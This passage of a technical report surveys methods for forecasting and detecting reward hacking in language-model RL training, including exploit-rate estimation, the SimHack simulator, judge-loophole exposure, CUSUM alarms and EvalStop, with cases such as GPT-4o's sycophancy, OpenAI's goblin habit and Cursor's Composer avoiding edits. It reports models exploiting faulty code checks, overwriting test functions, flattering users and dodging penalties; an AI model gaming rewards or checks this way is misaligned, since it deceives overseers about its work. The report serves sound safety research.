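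$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i\,\frac{p(z_i)}{q(z_i)}$$

Here $p$ is the opening's probability under the policy and $q$ is its probability under the source. $E_i$ is 1 if the policy writes a successful exploit when continuing from that opening, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the policy starts with "I could just read the expected answers" once in 10,000 rollouts, and half of those rollouts end in an exploit. The source uses this opening in a tenth of its samples. Out of 1,000 samples, about 100 begin this way, and about 50 of those end in an exploit. Each exploit has a weight of $0.0001/0.1 = 0.001$, so the estimate is $50 \times 0.001/1000$, or one in 20,000, which is correct for this route. If the policy also reaches an exploit once in 1,000 rollouts after ordinary reasoning that the source never produces, the estimate is 21 times lower than the overall exploit rate.

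A good source therefore has to write openings that lead to exploits and that the policy might plausibly write itself. EleutherAI's method for finding them is *reasoning interpolation*:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the policy on problems paired with exploits, leaving out any reasoning. This copy is the *donor*.
2. Let the donor reason before it answers. Because training didn't touch its reasoning directly, the text should still resemble the policy's own.
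3. Give the policy the first few words of that reasoning and let it continue.

Five-word openings from the donor's text typically had a probability of about one in seven million under the policy and led to exploits 4.1% of the time. Those that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote on request had a probability of about one in three trillion and led to exploits 0.5% of the time.

The group tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B as it learned to exploit faulty checks on its code. They measured the true rates by sampling up to 64 answers per problem.

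| Training step | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 25 | 0.031% | 1.1% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

Up to step 15, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. They also fluctuated by factors of a thousand or more, because each one depended on a handful of successful samples. They became roughly accurate only when ordinary sampling would have found the exploits anyway.

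The main cause seems to be that early exploits weren't deliberate. The group searched the reasoning behind successful exploits for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". At step 15, 62.5% of 56 exploits had no such word, compared with 16.7% of 192 at step 44. The donor's openings begin with a plan to exploit, so they miss exploits the model reaches by accident. Beigi and colleagues describe a similar case, where a policy at step 40 submitted an object that compares equal to everything and reasoned that this solved the problem. A monitor that relies on signs of intent could miss the period when training first reinforces the exploit.

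### Sixteen cases

The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first two or three checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the policy would eventually use each kind of exploit in more than 10% of its answers. The AUC was 0.90 with checkpoints up to about step 5 and 1.00 with those up to about step 14. At the later cutoff, the AUC was 0.82 with openings from an unrelated donor and 0.52, about the same as guessing, with openings written by Claude.

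The test had only 16 cases, covering eight kinds of exploit in two models. The model trained on exploits learned six of the eight, and the control, trained on ordinary data, learned none. An AUC compares every positive case with every negative one, which makes 60 pairs here, 48 of them between the two models. A score that only separated the two models would rank those 48 pairs correctly and about half of the other 12, for an AUC of 0.90. To reach 1.00, the method also had to rank the two exploits that the first model didn't learn below the six it did. That would happen by chance about once in 28 tries, so the result is encouraging but depends on the ranking of two cases.

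The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, with examples of exploits in every batch, so the model didn't have to find them itself. The group chose fine-tuning partly because it was cheaper and more predictable. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* had reported unexpected difficulty getting models to hack through reinforcement learning. The prompts contained hints about the weakness in each check. The donor had trained on the same exploits that the method was meant to forecast, so a team with no examples of an exploit couldn't train the donor.

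### Simulating the run in advance

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses a simulator to forecast, before a run begins, when hacking will take over. The simulator tracks only how often the policy would solve, hack or fail each training problem, not the network's weights. It needs data from a few real runs, which can use a smaller model.

For each problem, the simulator starts from the rates measured before training and stores them as log-ratios, $\log(p_{\text{correct}}/p_{\text{other}})$ and $\log(p_{\text{hack}}/p_{\text{other}})$. Training adds an offset $\Delta$ to each. A simulated step goes like this:

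1. Select the problems that the planned run would use at this step.
2. Draw the planned number of rollouts for each, at random, from its current rates.
3. Compute each rollout's advantage as GRPO would.
4. Update the offsets for every problem, including those that weren't in the batch:

$$\Delta^{\text{new}} = \Delta + \eta\,(a\,\Delta + b)$$

Each problem has its own $a$ and $b$ for correct solutions and for hacks, and $\eta$ follows the learning rate. The term with $a$ strengthens or weakens a change that training has already made in the model's behavior on a problem, while $b$ adds a new one. Both $a$ and $b$ depend on the rollouts just drawn and on fitted numbers that describe how success or hacking on one problem affects the others. The full version also smooths the updates over several steps.

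Suppose a problem starts with 30% correct solutions, 1% hacks and 69% failures, and training has raised the offsets to 0.5 for correct solutions and 2 for hacks. The relative weights are then $0.30e^{0.5}$, $0.01e^{2}$ and 0.69, which gives 39% correct solutions, 6% hacks and 55% failures.

Deng and colleagues collected 325 runs on LeetCode problems with Qwen3 models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. In most runs, the policy could write its own version of the function that tested its code. They fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, then simulated eight different training plans for the larger one, 100 times each. For comparison, they predicted the onset from five real runs of each plan. The table shows the error in the median onset, the step at which half of all rollouts hack.

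| Training plan | SimHack | Five real runs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first version | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second version | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Most-hacked problems first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Most-hacked problems last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easiest problems first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per problem instead of 16 | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per problem | 8.5% | 22.3% |
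| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator also ranked the plans well, with a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual order. The zeros in the first row probably mean that hacking didn't take over before the run ended, because the researchers set the onset to the last step in such cases. Without that row, SimHack's average error is 12.9%.

The simulation forecast better than real runs of the same plan, but the comparison put the real runs at a disadvantage. It split ten real runs into two groups of five and used one group to predict the other. When one group hacks late, the other tends to hack early, so the two groups differ by roughly twice as much as either differs from the middle of all ten. A forecast exactly at that middle would therefore have an error of about 12%. SimHack did about as well as this test can measure, which is impressive, but a team with ten real runs would probably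 have done as well.

SimHack's advantage nearly disappeared for early onsets. Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which a fifth of the runs would be hacking, which would matter more than the median to a team deciding how long it can safely train. Their loss penalizes a late prediction four times as heavily as an early one. SimHack's loss was 0.079, against 0.083 for five real runs.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and one run of the larger model took about 49. Measuring the starting rates also takes a lot of compute. At 1,024 samples for each of 992 problems, it requires about a million rollouts, roughly as many as 17 training runs, though a team can reuse the measurements for every plan with the same starting model. The forecasts can then help the team choose the order of training problems. Four orders that the researchers designed by hand and chose with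 the simulator delayed hacking by 96.6% on average, compared with four standard orders.

SimHack needs reference runs in which hacking occurred and a detector that labels it, so it can't predict an exploit nobody has seen. It also forecasts before training and doesn't update the forecast during the run.

### Why the starting rate doesn't settle the onset

Deng and colleagues found that some policies with a higher initial hacking rate took longer to reach 50% than policies that started lower. The same starting policy also reached 50% at very different times under different training plans.

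Two policies with the same overall hacking rate can learn to hack at different speeds, partly because a hack gets a smaller advantage when other rollouts in its group are correct. Suppose each GRPO group has 16 rollouts, and hacks earn the same reward as correct solutions. A single hack among 15 failures gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. If eight of the other rollouts are correct, the hack's advantage is only about 0.9. A policy that hacks mostly on problems it can't solve can therefore learn to hack faster. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is why hacking came early when easy problems went first, since that order groups the hard problems, which have few correct solutions, at the end.

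Experiments with prose show the same effect. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect (unrelated to the PRIME score), trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model to write short texts, with a visible reward for meeting requirements such as avoiding commas and a hidden bonus for using the word "silver". With the same prompts and bonus, the word reached half of all rollouts at step 38 when the visible reward was almost impossible to earn, and at step 77 when the model could gradually increase it.

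The company also varied the starting rate by rewarding different words in stories about an ancient forest.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

The order is as expected, and even the rarest word had reached 47.7% by step 100. The time for "copper" was 2.5 times that for "midnight". In the two-behavior model, this ratio would be 1.4 under the natural gradient and 4.6 under plain gradient ascent, so the result lies between the two, as the model predicted for GRPO. But the percentages are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the three rarest words appeared only one, two and three times in the sample. A forecast from such small counts would be very uncertain.

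### Why repeated runs differ

Runs of the same training plan also start hacking the reward at different steps. Wong and colleagues saw this variation in their experiments, and they judge a safeguard by the share of random seeds in which hacking occurs. A forecast should therefore give a range of steps.

Chance affects the timing of a shortcut most while the cue is rare. Suppose the cue appears in one of every 10,000 rollouts and the policy samples 256 rollouts per step, which gives it about a 2.5% chance of appearing at any given step. A tenth of runs would sample it by step 4, while another tenth wouldn't have sampled it by step 90. Because each reward makes the cue more likely to appear again, an early sample can make it become common sooner. At a prevalence of 1%, a batch contains two or three examples on average, and the timing varies much less. The timing also depends on which problems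 are in each batch, since a hack on an unsolved problem teaches the policy more than a hack on an easy one.

If runs of the same plan typically differ by 30 steps in when the shortcut becomes common, even a perfect model of the plan can't predict that point to within 10 steps for a single run. Signals from the live run could narrow the range, because they reflect what the policy has sampled.

### Counting how often the scorer pays

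A forecast can be much simpler if the training plan is fixed. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied AI judges that check mathematics answers and sometimes accept junk such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each kind of junk, they multiplied the share of the starting policy's answers that contained it by the share of problems on which the judge accepted it. They call this product the *exposure*. If 2% of answers are a lone "{" and the judge accepts 60% of them, about three rollouts in a training step of 256 are rewarded for it.

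Hacking occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs, and in all 12 the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Choosing by the judge's acceptance rate alone would have identified the right pattern in only six. The step at which hacking began was roughly inversely proportional to the exposure. Before training six further runs, the researchers recorded which pattern they expected the policy to exploit and a range for when hacking would begin. Both predictions were right in all six runs, although hacking began earlier than the specific step they predicted, at 62% to 73% of it.

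Exposure predicts only the first shortcut the policy adopts. In three of four runs with one type of setup, a pattern with low initial exposure later replaced the first one because the judge accepted it more often. All of the hacking occurred on hard problems. The policy also produced the patterns too rarely on its own for hacking to start within 300 steps, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it to produce them. Even so, the method takes little compute and could rank a judge's known weaknesses before training.

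### What length and formatting would require

Since a formatting cue only adds a bonus to an answer, the matching forecast would combine the cue's starting rate with its average bonus. In the CHERRL experiments, shortcuts with the same bonus had very different onsets, so the forecast would have to depend largely on the starting rate. For a stock phrase, a team could use the token probabilities to compute how likely the policy is to end an answer with it, without waiting for the phrase to appear in a sample or training a donor.

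PRIME's questions would be harder to adapt to formatting. A team could ask the policy whether a judge would prefer a bulleted version of advice about a bicycle chain, but many models could probably answer that before any reinforcement learning. A policy can also start using bullet points without reasoning about the judge. SimHack would be easier to adapt because a team could add "bulleted" and "plain" to its categories, but they would have to fit the effects of one problem on another using runs in which the format had spread.

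Length has no rare first example to wait for. Every answer has a length, so training can start to shift the average at the first step. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), provides a suitable formula. The paper is about models that agree with users' false beliefs, but its theorem covers any bounded measure $g$ of an answer. For weak optimization with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$,

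$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \approx \frac{1}{\beta}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(g, r)$$

A team can estimate the covariance from the starting policy's answers. If length has a standard deviation of 60 tokens, reward has one of 0.3, and their correlation is 0.25, the covariance is 4.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that answers will eventually grow by about 45 tokens. It doesn't predict when they will grow, or distinguish padding from longer answers that are better.

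The formula also assumes that the reward stays fixed during training. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) compared two runs from the same fine-tuned starting model. Average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens with a frozen reward, and from 553 to 648 with a reward that kept learning during the run. Length may also change for reasons unrelated to bias in the scorer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) found that answers grew longer or collapsed depending on the training data, and traced part of the change to the loss function. A length forecast would need to account for both the data and the loss function to avoid false alarms.

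Even with a perfect forecast of answer length, a team would need a rule for when growth counts as a shortcut. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark grew throughout GRPO training with a reward model, doubling from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. If the growth was steady, a team that tolerates 10% longer answers would date the shortcut's onset a tenth of the way through the run, and one that tolerates 50% would date it halfway through.

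## Running an alarm in a live training run

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) partly attributes this behavior to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes several changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

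Offline evaluation scores generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a live comparison liked it. But that comparison was a weak second measure because it also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it shared the new reward's bias. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but no launch evaluation measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. The rollout ran from Thursday, April 24 to Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage and internal signals that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

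The second case took months to solve. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. These mentions earned higher scores from a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. No evaluation score collapsed and no training metric spiked. OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, when users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal habits, and they found that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%.

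That didn't look alarming at the time. After GPT-5.4 mentioned the creatures even more, OpenAI found that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT's output. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause, and it also learned to mention the creatures often.

OpenAI later counted mentions of goblins over the course of training and found that they had risen by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. A word count during the run could have revealed the shortcut, but nobody had a reason to track that word.

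Monitoring let Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, catch a shortcut that its coding model, Composer, had learned. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor was already tracking the rate of edits, so it noticed the rate falling and changed the reward. This is Cursor's own account of a problem it chose to publish, so it doesn't show how often monitoring works.

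### From a signal to an alarm

An alarm needs a baseline, a threshold and a rule for combining successive readings. Suppose a team counts bulleted answers among 512 rollouts at every step. If 5% have bullets at the start, chance alone makes the measured share vary with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The simplest rule sounds an alarm when a single reading is three standard deviations above the baseline, at 8%. If the true share rose to 6% and stayed there, only about one reading in 44 would cross that line.

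A *change-point rule* looks for a lasting change instead of one extreme reading. The best-known is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses its one-sided form to spot suspicious prompts. With $x_t$ for the reading at check $t$, and $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ for the baseline mean and standard deviation,

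$$Z_t = \frac{x_t - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}, \qquad W_t = \max\{0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t - k\}, \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The alarm sounds when $W_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Because the slack $k$ is subtracted at each check, the sum keeps returning to zero while the readings are ordinary. Here is an invented example with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$.

| Check | Bulleted answers | $Z_t$ | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 0.2 | 0 |
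| 2 | 4.1% | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 6.6% | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 6.2% | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 7 | 7.1% | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 7.0% | 2.0 | 5.9 (alarm) |

No single reading reached 8%. The usual estimate of when the change began is the last check at which the sum was zero, here check 2. That marks the start of the rise, which can come long before onset if onset is defined by prevalence.

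According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, the best slack $k$ for detecting a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations is $\delta/2$, which gives the shortest average delay of any chart with the same rate of false alarms. Once $k is chosen, the threshold $h$ sets that rate. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* reports that a chart with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ that monitors both rises and falls gives one false alarm per 465 checks on average. Monitoring only rises roughly doubles the average interval between false alarms. By a standard approximation, the chart takes about 10 checks on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation. The three-standard-deviation rule takes 44 and gives slightly more false alarms.

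This could provide a lot of warning for a cue that a team already counts. In the earlier example, the cue starts at 1% of rollouts and its log-odds rise by 0.01 per step. With 512 rollouts per step and the same settings, the sum would typically cross the threshold around step 40, when only about 1.5% of rollouts contain the cue. Under CHERRL's definition, that shortcut starts at step 294. But the alarm would also sound if self-praise became more common for a harmless reason. Counts this small are also skewed, which makes false alarms more frequent than the formula predicts.

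Some evidence from language models suggests that adding up readings helps. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) looks for the point in an answer where a model starts making things up. At the same false-alarm rate, a CUSUM with a learned score took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onsets it caught, while a linear detector that judged each token separately took 31. However, this change occurs within one answer, not during training.

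The standard settings assume that readings are independent, but training metrics usually aren't, because each policy is a slightly altered copy of the last. iTeh's *Control charts*, a summary of an international standard on CUSUM, lists such dependence as a special situation. By a rough calculation, a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.5 shortens the average interval between false alarms from over 900 checks to well under 100.

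The baseline is also uncertain. A mean estimated from 20 checks is typically off by 0.22 standard deviations, and if it is too low by that much, false alarms occur about once every 170 checks. A larger problem is that the normal level shifts as the policy improves. Earlier runs with the same prompts and no known hacking would make a better baseline than the first few steps of the current run. A probe would also need recalibrating. Theory can guide the choice of $k$ and $h$, but deciding what counts as normal takes engineering judgment.

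### How many alarms are right

Akter and colleagues set one detection threshold at the 90th percentile of anomaly scores from training data. If those data contain no hacking, a tenth of ordinary readings will exceed such a threshold. Even much stricter thresholds cause trouble when a team checks often. Suppose each check has a 2% chance of a false alarm. In a clean run with 50 independent checks, the chance of at least one is

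$$1 - 0.98^{50} \approx 0.64$$

Checking one signal 50 times carries the same chance of a false alarm as checking 50 signals once. Keeping that chance at 5% for the whole run requires a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.1% per check. If the signals tend to rise together, the chance is lower than calculated, but they also provide less independent evidence.

The value of an alarm further depends on how common hacking is. Suppose 20% of runs hack, and the alarm fires in 80% of those and in 30% of clean runs. For 1,000 runs we get:

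| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Clean | 240 | 560 | 800 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

Only 160 of the 400 alarms, or 40%, are correct. That share would fall to 24% if the alarm fired in 64% of clean runs, as in the example with 50 checks, and rise to 80% if it fired in 5% of them. The absence of an alarm is somewhat reassuring, since it lowers the chance that the run hacks from 20% to about 7%. A team can learn these rates for its own runs only by testing the alarm on many runs whose outcome it has established in some other way.

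The same arithmetic makes it hard to search for cues that nobody has thought of. A program could count every word in the rollouts, which would include "goblin" even if nobody suspected it. With 50,000 words and a 2% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 1,000 ordinary words at every check. Limiting it to one false alarm per 20 checks would require a rate of one in a million per word, or a threshold of about 4.75 standard deviations. A common word could still cross that threshold quickly, but a rare one would have to appear in many more rollouts first.

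### Stopping when held-out scores fall

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, propose an alarm that acts automatically. It is meant for platforms where many customers train models on shared processors:

1. Evaluate each model on a held-out benchmark at regular intervals, by default after every 15% of the planned training.
2. Count consecutive declines in the score, and reset the count whenever the score doesn't fall.
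3. After two declines in a row, stop the run, keep its best checkpoint and give the processors to another job.

EvalStop was tested in a simulator, with no models trained. Each test had 200 jobs and was repeated with five random seeds. In the main test, 80% of the jobs were RLHF runs, and 60% of those hacked. The score of a hacking run peaked 55% to 75% of the way through and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30, while the score of a healthy run kept rising, apart from noise. EvalStop caught 99.3% of the hacking runs, and 98.3% of its stops were correct. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss leveled off caught 38.3% of the hacking runs.

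The reported false-alarm rate of 1.5% is too low, because it seems to include other kinds of fine-tuning jobs that never hacked. A simpler rule that stopped every RLHF run, including all the healthy ones, had a false-alarm rate of only 64.5%. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the reported rate by 64.5%, which assumes that all of EvalStop's false alarms were in RLHF runs.

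| Noise in each score (standard deviation) | Stops that were right | Hacking runs caught | Reported false-alarm rate | Rate among healthy RLHF runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% | 11% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% | 22% |

The simulated healthy runs are also unusually easy to recognize, whereas a real run may level off and still be healthy. If its true quality is constant and the noise is independent, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in falling order. EvalStop would then have about a 52% chance of stopping the run within six evaluations, and about a 97% chance within 20. Evaluating every 5% of the way through training raised the saving in the simulation from 10% to 24% of the planned computing time, but it would cause many more false alarms on a plateau. Zhang and colleagues say the main missing test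 is on real training records, and suggest that more careful change-point methods could handle noisier scores.

Held-out scores can give a useful warning during a real run. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent trained on the sum of five rewards, one for correct answers and four for good search habits. Around step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training score had climbed to about 0.50, but its held-out accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302, so regular evaluations could have revealed the problem at least 300 steps earlier.

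EvalStop would probably have missed both of OpenAI's cases, because the evaluation scores didn't fall. It would also have trouble detecting the two CHERRL shortcuts that limited the rise in the model's medical score but didn't stop it.

### A schedule for measurements

Verma also proposes a schedule for looking inside the policy during training. The main entries are as follows.

| Measurement | When | What it should reveal |
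|---|---|---|
| Change in token probabilities on a fixed set of neutral prompts | Every 25–50 steps | Drift in general behavior |
| Direction in which internal activations have moved | Every checkpoint | Changes in the model's representation |
| How evenly the model uses its specialized subnetworks, if it has them | Every checkpoint | Reliance on only a few of them |
| Effective sample size of the rollouts | Every update | Rollouts from an outdated policy |
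| What the model attends to at key decisions | Selected checkpoints | Clues to a cause |

The measurements added about 9% to the cost of a full run. Verma used them to explain differences between runs, not to predict reward hacking, and they have no reported detection or false-alarm rate. The guide lists an automatic alarm for reward hacking as an open problem and suggests tracking the gap between training reward and held-out accuracy.

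For the ordinary training curves, the guide suggests starting thresholds, such as intervening when the policy's *entropy* (how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens) stays below 0.10 for about ten steps. These thresholds are based on one practitioner's experience with one or a few processors. In one false alarm the guide describes, Verma stopped a run near step 50 because of low entropy, then resumed it, and its validation score rose from 0.586 to 0.653 over the next 20 steps.

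Collecting metrics takes time on a large cluster. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run on about 6,000 processors in which collection initially took 15 seconds. Logging every 100 steps kept the average delay to 0.15 seconds per step but lost most of the detail. After the developers combined the measurements into fewer messages, collection took about a second, and they could log every 10 steps. More frequent logging could matter for an alarm, since some of the CHERRL shortcuts went from uncommon to dominant in less than 100 steps.

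Verma also recommends saving the rollouts, each part of the reward, and the version of the code that computed it. If the rollouts take up too much space, Verma recommends keeping only a sample. A team that does so should count features in the full set first, because with 51 rollouts per step instead of 512, the standard deviation in the bullet-point example would be about three percentage points instead of one.

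### After an alarm

With 240 false alarms for every 160 true ones, ending every flagged run would end more clean runs than hacking ones, so it makes sense to inspect rollouts before ending a run. If a feature appears in 5% of rollouts, a person needs to read 59 random ones for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 1.5%, they need to read 199, so it helps to start with rollouts that the detector flagged.

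OpenAI confirmed a suspicion in its goblin investigation using text it already had. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets, which identified it as the faulty reward. The paired outputs may have differed in other ways too, so scoring the same answer with and without the word would be stronger evidence.

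Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that people find when a feature began to spread by following much the same procedure as their log-reading agent. A team with 20 saved checkpoints could locate the change in about five comparisons by checking the middle of the remaining interval each time, provided the feature never becomes less common. The evidence comes from three successful cases and one partial failure, mostly with shortcuts that leave obvious traces in the text.

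Returning to an earlier checkpoint removes what the policy has learned since then but doesn't change what the reward favors. In the two-behavior model, a team that goes back from 16% prevalence to 1% and continues with the same reward will see reliance on the cue spread again. OpenAI's return to the previous GPT-4o worked because the older model had trained without the new combination of rewards. The rollback took about 24 hours, and in the meantime the company reduced the flattery by changing the model's system prompt.

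Repairing the reward without rolling back training can work, but the policy may keep the ability to hack, as it did when Beigi and colleagues repaired a faulty test suite. How far to roll back therefore depends on how much training a team is willing to repeat, and the change-point estimate is only a rough guide.

A repair also has to address the right fault. Verma first suspected that the search agent's answers were too long for the limit and doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The next attempt changed the reward itself. With $F_1$ for the overlap between an answer and the correct one, and $A$ for the sum of the four rewards and penalties for search habits, the new reward was

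$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A$$

A completely wrong answer now earned nothing for good search habits, and a perfect one earned 73% of $A$. Verma reports that the hacking stopped. The same formula wouldn't remove a bonus for bullet points from correct advice about a bicycle chain, because correct answers would still receive it. For a cue like that, a team would have to change the scorer, as OpenAI did when it removed the reward that favored goblins. Penalizing whatever a detector flags can make the detector unreliable. Wang, Tian and colleagues consider this tension fundamental to monitoring during training.

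Filtering the data matters when a developer reuses a policy's outputs to train other models. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, which helps explain how the habit could outlast the Nerdy personality. OpenAI then filtered out training data containing creature words. GRIFT's experiments are more direct evidence that selecting rollouts can help, though not for style cues. Filtering by keyword requires some care, because OpenAI's search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal habits but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.
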